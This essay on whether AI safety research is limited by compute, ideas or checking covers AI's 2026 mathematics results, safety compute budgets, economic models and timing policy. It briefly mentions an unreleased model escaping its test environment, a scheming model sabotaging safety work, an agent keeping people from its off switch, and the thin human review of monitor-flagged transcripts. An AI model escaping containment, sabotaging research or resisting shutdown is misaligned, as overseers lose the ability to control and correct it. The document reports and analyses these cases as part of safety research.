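Mathematics offers a better test of whether AI can produce new ideas, because many of its open problems had resisted every known method for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 372 such problems. It had given its agents about 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). An average solution used as much compute as about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi wrote that most of the solutions came from a single prompt.

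In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

AI does not seem to be mainly good at finding counterexamples, which sometimes takes a lot of searching and little insight. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

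A counterexample can also contain a new idea that helps with other problems. In May, an OpenAI system disproved a 1946 conjecture, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, human researchers adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

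OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found that OpenAI's proof depended on a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She still thought there might be a proof that used a more natural code.

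The clearest credit to AI comes from a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Since 2000, the best guaranteed running time for an algorithm that makes no random choices had been proportional to m × α, where m is the number of possible links and α is a function that grows extremely slowly. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α, making the running time proportional to m alone. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work.

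Companies can also direct this ability at problems they choose. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars' worth of compute into the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. OpenAI's model then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

On 23 November, both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations need very large numbers of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) noted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gave a somewhat stronger bound. Different proofs from two companies are better evidence of a general ability than a proof from only one, which could be luck.

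These results make it hard to argue that compute can't produce new ideas. People who think safety research needs ideas more than compute can still argue that alignment research lacks the conditions that made the results possible.

### What a proof checker adds

A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. It passed several independent checks, but an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Lean proof later shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and Fields medallists began to understand it, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

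A reliable check also makes failed attempts almost harmless. OpenAI's agents solved about 9% of the problems they were given, and that was enough for a historic result. Suppose instead that agents produced 4,000 arguments that some AI system was safe, of which 372 were sound, and reviewers accepted every sound argument but also 10% of the others. Reviewers would then accept about 363 unsound arguments, nearly half of all those they accepted. Producing ten times as many arguments would not improve that proportion.

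OpenAI released checking code for only 127 of its 372 problems, so people still have to judge many of the other proofs. They can at least check each proof one step at a time, using definitions everybody accepts.

Alignment benchmarks are less reliable than either kind of check. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Using several benchmarks at once helped, but someone had to choose them, and the researchers found it hard to predict which ones would lead to improvements elsewhere.

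Physics gives a rough idea of what happens without such a check. Defector reported that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is only one attempt at an exceptionally hard problem, but even a consistent theory would have needed experiments to show that it described the real world.

### Problems in alignment theory

Alignment theorists can state some of their problems as theorems. The theory of debate belongs to complexity theory, like the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP. A theorist could ask, for example, whether some form of debate lets an honest agent with limited computation win in every equilibrium against an opponent who hides the flaw in an argument. If an AI system proved that such a debate exists, a computer could check the proof. Researchers would still need experiments to test whether real judges and trained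 models meet the theorem's assumptions.

The supply of good research problems may be limited. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that AI was using up fruitful open problems faster than mathematicians could replace them. Anyone can invent endless problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them teaches nobody anything. Alignment is a much younger field than mathematics, so it has had less time to build up problems whose solutions would matter.

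In other parts of alignment theory, the difficulty is choosing the right definitions. Suppose a theorist defines an obedient agent as one that never disables its off switch. An AI system might find an agent and prove that it meets this definition, even though the agent would stop people from reaching the switch. Lean would accept the proof, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the definitions.

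But AI systems can invent concepts too, as the new code in the Unique Games proof shows. That code served a goal people had already stated precisely. Theorists might therefore list the properties they want from an agent that accepts shutdown, and have AI systems either find a definition that satisfies all of them or prove that none exists. If the resulting agent exploited a loophole, the theorists would learn which property they had left out. Someone would still have to recognise the loophole, but that could be easier than inventing the definition.

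AI is already helping with mathematics close to this area. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which came out of a training programme for AI safety researchers, studies agents whose present and future selves can reach outcomes that are bad for both. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI. Because the work extends the author's earlier model, it is better evidence that AI can help develop a theory than that AI can choose one. A harder test would be a problem that alignment theorists had already posed and failed to solve.

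Anthropic has a different plan for work that no proof or benchmark can check. If agents found a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked across many kinds of task, the company could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as research plans. The method would have to work on tasks very different from those it was tested on. The best method from the April study already did much worse on code than on mathematics.

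## Whether safety researchers have been short of compute

AI agents can turn compute into safety research only if safety researchers get the compute. Inside an AI company, safety researchers compete for chips with colleagues who train the next model or serve customers. If they have often been short of compute, part of the slow progress in safety may come from a shortage that money could fix.

### The Superalignment pledge

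When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year. Kahn (2024) then reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the company had never come close to keeping its promise. About six people familiar with the team's work said it got far less than 20% in the company's quarterly compute budgets. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

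Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

The pledge was also vague. The team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI could have counted other teams' work toward the pledge, because it had promised the compute to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute.

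Leike resigned in May 2024. In posts on X, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder and harder to do. But compute was only part of the dispute, as he also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered the posts in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

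OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike on X and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. The passages Kahn quoted don't mention the 20%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. As a rough measure of the pledge, a fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips, or more than 800 for each of the team's roughly 25 members. The pledge could have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. By 2025, though, 20,600 chips would have been only 1.2% of OpenAI's compute.

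The refusals are good evidence that the team wanted more compute than it had, but weaker evidence that more compute would have made AI much safer, because nobody ran the experiments it would have allowed. A team that doesn't pay for its chips has little reason to limit its requests. Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams. The team published its best-known work, on weak-to-strong supervision, in December 2023, during the shortage.

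### What companies spend on safety now

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI used about 12%.

The estimate covers one week and leaves out the compute used to serve customers. If a company divides its compute evenly between research and customers, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI roughly did in 2025, 6% of research compute is 3% of the total. Outsiders also have to rely for now on Anthropic's own account of how it uses its compute. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

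No comparable figure is public for OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI did give a figure of about 20% for the compute overhead of safety monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But that overhead is for watching models, not for research into new safety methods, so it can't be compared with the 2023 pledge or Anthropic's 6%.

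There is no public figure for Google DeepMind either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that even DeepMind's total compute is unclear, because outsiders know roughly how much its parent company owns but not how much of that DeepMind uses.

Data on staff numbers are hardly better. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion column from March 2026, gives an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff, about 3% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own figures. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a safety researcher typically has more or less compute than a colleague who works on capability.

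A small share can still be a lot of compute. If OpenAI had spent 6% of its research compute on safety in 2025, its safety researchers would have had the equivalent of about 51,000 H100s, which is more than 40% of all the compute the company had in 2023.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload so that auditors can check how much compute goes to capability research. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That should be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, but perhaps not to measure a share of compute used for safety as small as Anthropic's.

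*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models taking compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic one. The best rule that also took compute from capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. The model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous, so it can't be used to test whether safety research actually works that way.

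### Researchers outside the companies

Academics and non-profits have far less compute. One source of compute for them has been the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, including up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before.

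The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that more than 800 teams applied and 60 received grants. That is an average of £450,000 per grant.

At an illustrative price of £2 per chip-hour, Amazon's £5 million would keep about 285 chips running for a year. An equal split would give each project fewer than five. The fund instead decided on credits case by case, and it has not said how much compute each project received.

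The grant announcement promised another round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Still, a small budget can pay for useful experiments. The AI agents in Anthropic's April study cost about $18,000, much less than the fund's smallest grant of £50,000. Testing the agents' methods in a production training system would have been harder for outsiders, who would have needed Anthropic's permission as well as chips.

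### Complements and substitutes

Whether more compute helps depends partly on how well it can replace other things that researchers need. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, C is compute, and L is research labour or ideas. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, and determines the elasticity of substitution:

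σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

An elasticity (σ) of 2 means that if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, an organisation that minimises its costs will use about 2% more compute per worker. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1, and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, adding more of one while the other stays fixed eventually has almost no effect.

Suppose a is 0.5, and C, L and Y all start at 1. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so ten times as much compute multiplies output by √10, or about 3.16. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the same increase in compute raises output only to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.82. Even unlimited compute could not raise it above 1/0.5, or 2.

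| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the compute | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | None |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

If labour also grows tenfold, output grows tenfold in every row.

Even when the elasticity is low, more compute can help a team that starts with very little, until ideas become scarce. Take a team with σ = 0.5 and a tenth as much compute as in the example. Ten times as much compute would multiply its output by 5.5, from 0.18 to 1. The next tenfold increase would raise output only to the 1.82 in the table. Superalignment's researchers could therefore have been right that they badly needed more chips, even if alignment mostly depends on ideas.

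The results also depend on a, the weight on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend their money efficiently, this suggests that a is closer to two-thirds for AI research in general. Ten times as much compute would then multiply output by 4.64 if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no amount of extra compute could more than triple output.

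### Estimates for AI research

Economists who study AI research usually ask the opposite question: how far could progress speed up if AI supplied almost unlimited research labour while the number of chips stayed fixed? The answer depends on the same elasticity, and when a is 0.5, the ceilings on the speed-up are also the same.

Earlier work often had to assume a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, used 1 in its growth model and acknowledged that a lower value would make it worth investing more in human scientists.

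Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from estimates for the wider economy that put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which is an elasticity of substitution between about 0.45 and 0.87. Depending on the estimate, AI progress with compute fixed could speed up by a maximum of between about 2 and 100 times. An elasticity of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, implies a maximum of about 6 times.

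Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible than this, with an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Better researchers can design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. Economists have also mostly measured the effects of small changes in the number of workers relative to machines, not the effects of workers becoming much smarter or thinking much faster.

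History gives some support to this view. A LessWrong comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates that compute for AI experiments has changed by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour on frontier research by three or four. If the two were strong complements, whichever was scarcer should have severely limited progress for much of that time.

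Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their mix of compute and staff as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each of one company in one year.

Their first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Their second model, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

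The two models give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Compute was getting cheaper relative to labour, so companies seem to have been replacing labour with it. But the largest AI models were growing so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to labour. If companies spent more on these experiments anyway, they probably couldn't do without them.

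The data don't show which model is right. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first model's estimate fell to 0.89. They described the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts experiments at 90% of research and development compute and final training runs at 10%. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warned that both of their estimates could be wrong if it had changed a lot. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

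Forethought had already objected to the argument about near-frontier experiments, on the grounds that algorithms have kept improving even though models have grown so fast that researchers can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* offers some evidence against this objection. The algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

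### Theory, interpretability and large training runs

These estimates cover AI research in general and don't separate safety, where compute needs vary widely. The Alignment Project funded economists at Yale and MIT who model how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. It also funded two Stanford researchers who want to test a more predictable training method "at meaningful scale". Another hundred chips would probably help the second project much more than the first.

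Theorists have traditionally needed little compute beyond their own computers. Their a in the formula is close to zero, so more chips for experiments would barely help them, whatever the elasticity. The hundreds of mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are consistent with this, because OpenAI used its chips to run AI mathematicians, which increased labour (L) rather than compute for experiments (C).

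Interpretability researchers can often work on small models, and a better method may help them more than extra chips. But some of their questions are about a particular large model. To build a complete dictionary of its features, they would need a great deal of compute and a way to tell whether any features are missing. Compute and ideas may therefore substitute for each other while researchers develop a method, but researchers may need both to apply it to a frontier model.

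Large training experiments probably have the lowest elasticity, because clever researchers can choose better experiments but can't replace them. Somebody eventually has to put a frontier model through months of reinforcement learning to find out whether a safety method survives it. Forethought's point about learning from smaller experiments is weaker here, because safety researchers worry about failures that appear only in the most capable systems.

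AI systems that can do research let a company turn compute into labour. Whitfill and Wu count total labour as the number of people plus the number of AI researchers that a company's chips can run. A company could then use some new chips for experiments and others to run AI researchers. If experimental compute and total labour both rose tenfold, output would rise tenfold even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. But this works only if AI can do all of the research. If people still have to choose the problems or judge the results, their time becomes the fixed input and again puts a ceiling on output.

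Companies could test how much of this applies to them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomised compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Managers of safety teams could answer the same question, but doubling compute may be too small a change for their answers to reveal much. With a = 0.5, twice the compute multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.41 if σ is 1, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the compute would make the difference much clearer.

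## What each answer implies for timing

A safety team could get ten times the compute and still fall behind if AI speeds up capability research sooner or more than safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) forecasts which kinds of research will become ten times faster first.

### A forecast for ten areas

The forecast rates five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, each from 1 (hard for AI to speed up) to 10 (easy). The author combined his own ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own slightly more weight. The weighted scores average 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capability, so he expects most capability areas to speed up first.

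| Factor | Weight | Average for safety | Average for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering, not insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little harm from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Capability research scores higher on average than safety research, mainly because of feedback. Without that factor, the two averages would differ by less than 0.1 points. Safety's one large advantage is that it depends less on compute, so extra AI researchers can help even when chips are scarce. If compute dependence were left out instead, capability's lead would grow from about 1.2 points to 3.2.

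The areas within each group also differ a lot. Agent scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, scores highest, at 7.35. Better algorithms for pretraining score only 5.37, because researchers need so much compute to test them. That is lower than AI control, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Alignment theory comes last, at 4.04, with very low ratings for feedback and for its reliance on insight. The forecast appeared before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems later in 2026. If both ratings rose to 8, alignment theory would score about 7.1, close to the top. But only problems that theorists can state as theorems deserve ratings that high.

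The author spent about a week on the forecast and warned that the result is sensitive to the weights. For example, doubling the weight on compute would nearly close the gap. The model also leaves out how easily researchers can divide the work, where people slow it down, and what happens when researchers move between fields. A large advance in AI might also speed up all ten areas almost at once, and then their order would matter much less.

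A commenter objected to the ratings for task length, arguing that once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, capability researchers will need longer tasks to tell a better system from a worse one. Each test will then take longer, unless they can speed it up or find a quicker substitute. The commenter thought many areas of alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours, so their feedback would stay quick while feedback in capability research slowed.

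Some capability research would escape this problem. Pretraining researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, and people who make training cheaper can hold the model's ability constant. The commenter later decided that the objection was about feedback rather than task length, which makes it more important because feedback has two and a half times the weight. But quick tests help alignment researchers only if they measure the right thing.

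### How much delay would be needed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that dangerous AI systems and the methods to make them safe each need ten more years of research at today's pace. Suppose also that AI makes capability research ten times faster now, but doesn't do the same for safety research until two years from now.

The dangerous systems arrive after one year. Safety researchers do two years of work in the first two years and the remaining eight years of work in 0.8 years, so they finish after 2.8 years. Somebody would have to delay the dangerous systems by 1.8 years for the safety work to be done in time.

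If safety research speeds up first instead, the methods arrive after one year and the dangerous systems after 2.8. That leaves 1.8 years to test the methods and get every company to use them.

In general, if W years of work remain and research becomes k times faster after τ years, the work takes

τ + (W − τ)/k

years, as long as it isn't finished before the speed-up starts. The compute, ideas and checking positions imply different values for safety research. If compute is enough, AI agents could speed up safety research as soon as they speed up capability research. If new ideas are necessary, the speed-up may start later, or one step may take just as long as it would today. If checking is the limit, the speed-up may be smaller. For example, if people have to do a third of the work themselves, research can become at most three times faster.

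The table assumes that dangerous systems still arrive after one year.

| Speed of safety research | Safety methods arrive after | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster now | 1 year | None |
| Ten times faster after two years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| The same, but the last year of work can't go faster | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Three times faster now | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

A small speed-up now can therefore leave a longer gap than a large one that starts in two years. So asking when AI will begin to help with safety research isn't enough.

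Capability research may also speed up by less than ten times if the number of chips stays fixed. One of the limits that Forethought derived from estimates for the wider economy is six times. At that limit, the dangerous systems would arrive after about 1.7 years, and the delay needed would fall to 1.1 years. Forethought puts the chance of a very fast takeoff without new hardware at 10% to 40%. It defines such a takeoff as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year, where better algorithms count as extra compute.

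The illustration is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes only one level of danger. If nobody slowed capability research, then during the 1.8 years that safety was behind, it would make another 18 years of progress at today's pace. The finished safety methods might then be designed for systems that companies no longer used.

### The critical period

Some people accept that most safety research will come late and want to plan for it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* says some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, and it argues against this view. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a similar belief, that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", as a key motivation for several popular research agendas. Leike's plan to build a trusted AI researcher and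 then run many copies of it fits this view, but it doesn't require such a short period.

Researchers would have to go ten times faster to finish ten years of work in one year, and 20 times faster to finish it in six months. At 20 times the speed, people could do no more than 5% of the work themselves.

The plan also needs a huge amount of compute. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* considers a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as in its starting example, over four months instead of twelve. The developers could then run 100 times as many copies, or 1.5 million AI researchers for 15 months. But that assumes the compute goes to safety. If safety got only 6%, the share of research compute that Anthropic reported for one week in July, there would be 90,000 AI researchers working on it.

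People would also need good reason to trust the first of these researchers. Even if it isn't scheming, people could misjudge its successor, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

Evaluations would also have to be ready in advance. If researchers spent the first three months of a six-month period building tests and giving agents access to data, half the period would be gone. Some people who expect a critical period therefore think months of preparation now are worthwhile even if they save only days later.

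Harder failures take long runs to observe, which is a reason to doubt that so much work would fit into a few months. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues worried that alignment research might progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get, though they didn't expect such failures to stop it.

In six months, researchers can run more than 8,700 half-hour tests one after another, but only 26 week-long ones. More chips would let them run more week-long tests at once, but they would still have to wait a week for results before designing the next round. The commenter who expected alignment research to keep its quick feedback may be right about many failures but wrong about the hardest ones.

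### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The evidence on the present pace is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant overall speed-up in the company's AI research. According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that agents handled entirely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

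Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an index based on 92 tests. The index rose about 30% faster after 1 April (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more investment and compute.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in November. In an interview covered by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the measurement covered only about six months. AI may also have helped a lot with particular models without yet making the whole research process much faster.

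Anthropic's figures suggest faster change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed.

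Even a doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up in the illustration. At twice today's pace, ten years of work would still take five years. The figures also don't show that safety research has sped up as much, because they come from well-specified tasks, and the ten-area forecast predicts that AI will help most where researchers can easily measure success.

People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model, but companies have a strong incentive to remove them. Anthropic reported that Claude's sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for people. Without the waiting, the sessions could finish five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues say leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

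People already read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitors flag each week. If checking limits progress, a company that speeds up research by reviewing less of it may produce more results without learning which ones to trust.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see AI improving faster on tasks with verifiable answers than on open-ended ones. Slow adoption would give institutions more time to prepare. But inside a company that automates its own research, this growing gap would probably help capability research more than alignment research.

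### Reserving compute for safety

If compute limits safety research, the obvious policy is to reserve some for it. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests that AI companies could eventually have to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and 70% on outside customers, which would leave 5% for capability research.

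A company might call its capability research "safety" to get around such a rule. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of work done with the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then be funding research that its competitors could also use. But companies might also keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse it.

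The best argument for acting early is that knowledge lasts. In Gan's model, safety research reduces the danger from every later system, so a company should devote relatively more compute to safety at the start. But if progress is limited mainly by ideas or checking, giving safety a large share of compute could instead produce many more trials of known methods.

Safety research can also make models more capable. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute reserved for safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. That would double the effective share for capability research from 5% to 10%.

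### Early access to new models

A company could also follow the ten-area forecast's suggestion to use each new model only for safety research for one month before applying it to capability research. If the model makes safety research ten times faster, that month produces as much safety research as ten months at today's pace.

The AI Futures Project makes a related proposal that companies could use a model for AI research only after it is about nine months old. Exempting safety research would give safety teams a nine-month head start, equal to 7.5 years of work at a tenfold speed-up. The group would like this exemption, but would drop it if it made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around.

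Early access does little for safety researchers who can't make good use of the new model. It also means using a company's least tested system for research meant to make AI safe, and a scheming model could sabotage that work. A month of early access leaves time for only four week-long tests, so safety researchers might not find out whether they can trust the model before everyone else starts using it.

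A company that waits a month on its own also lets its competitors gain a month on it. A rule requiring all companies to wait would solve this within one country, but to enforce it, auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

### Funding theory now

People who think new ideas must come first have a good reason to fund theory before AI can help with it. The value of funding it early depends on what AI will be able to do later. In the illustration, an extra year of safety work now saves about five weeks if AI could later have done that work ten times faster, but it can save a full year if AI could not have sped it up.

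Preparing problems for AI may be almost as valuable. If theorists turn a vague problem into one AI agents can work on, and the tenfold speed-up starts after one year instead of two, safety methods arrive about 11 months earlier. This could justify paying people to find definitions and build measurements even if AI later does most of the proofs and experiments.

The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa expects AI to take over well-specified technical work before it takes over stating problems precisely, and therefore advises funders to support researchers with good judgement. The forecast's author similarly suggests that people concentrate on ideas and threat models, write detailed research proposals, and publish their failed experiments so that AI systems can learn from them. He is most enthusiastic about building tools to automate safety research, although he acknowledges they could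 also speed up capability research.

One argument against funding theory now is that funders may not recognise good work. Another is that theorists may spend years on a kind of AI that companies never build. A third is that, given AI's results in mathematics in 2026, some problems that would take a theorist years may soon take an AI system hours. Working on those problems now is a poor use of scarce human time unless people need to solve them to decide what to ask next.

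### Slowing capability research

More time could help safety research whichever answer is right, because researchers could use it to run experiments, look for ideas or check results. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith argues that time matters even if AI systems do all the alignment research, because they too would need time to finish it.

In the illustration, a government could get the full 1.8-year delay without stopping capability research, by limiting the speed-up in that research to about 3.6 times instead of ten. But one country may not be able to wait that long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped. It thinks an international agreement could allow a delay of years or even decades.

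Carlsmith doesn't think countries will necessarily race regardless of what their rivals do. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too. If the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which may be far more than the country would accept to win. Both countries could therefore prefer to go slowly as long as each believes the other will.

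This works only if both governments take the danger seriously. Carlsmith also worries that enforcing an agreement could concentrate power, and that a badly designed one could help authoritarian governments. Another risk is that chips and unused ideas build up during a slowdown and cause a sudden jump when it ends.

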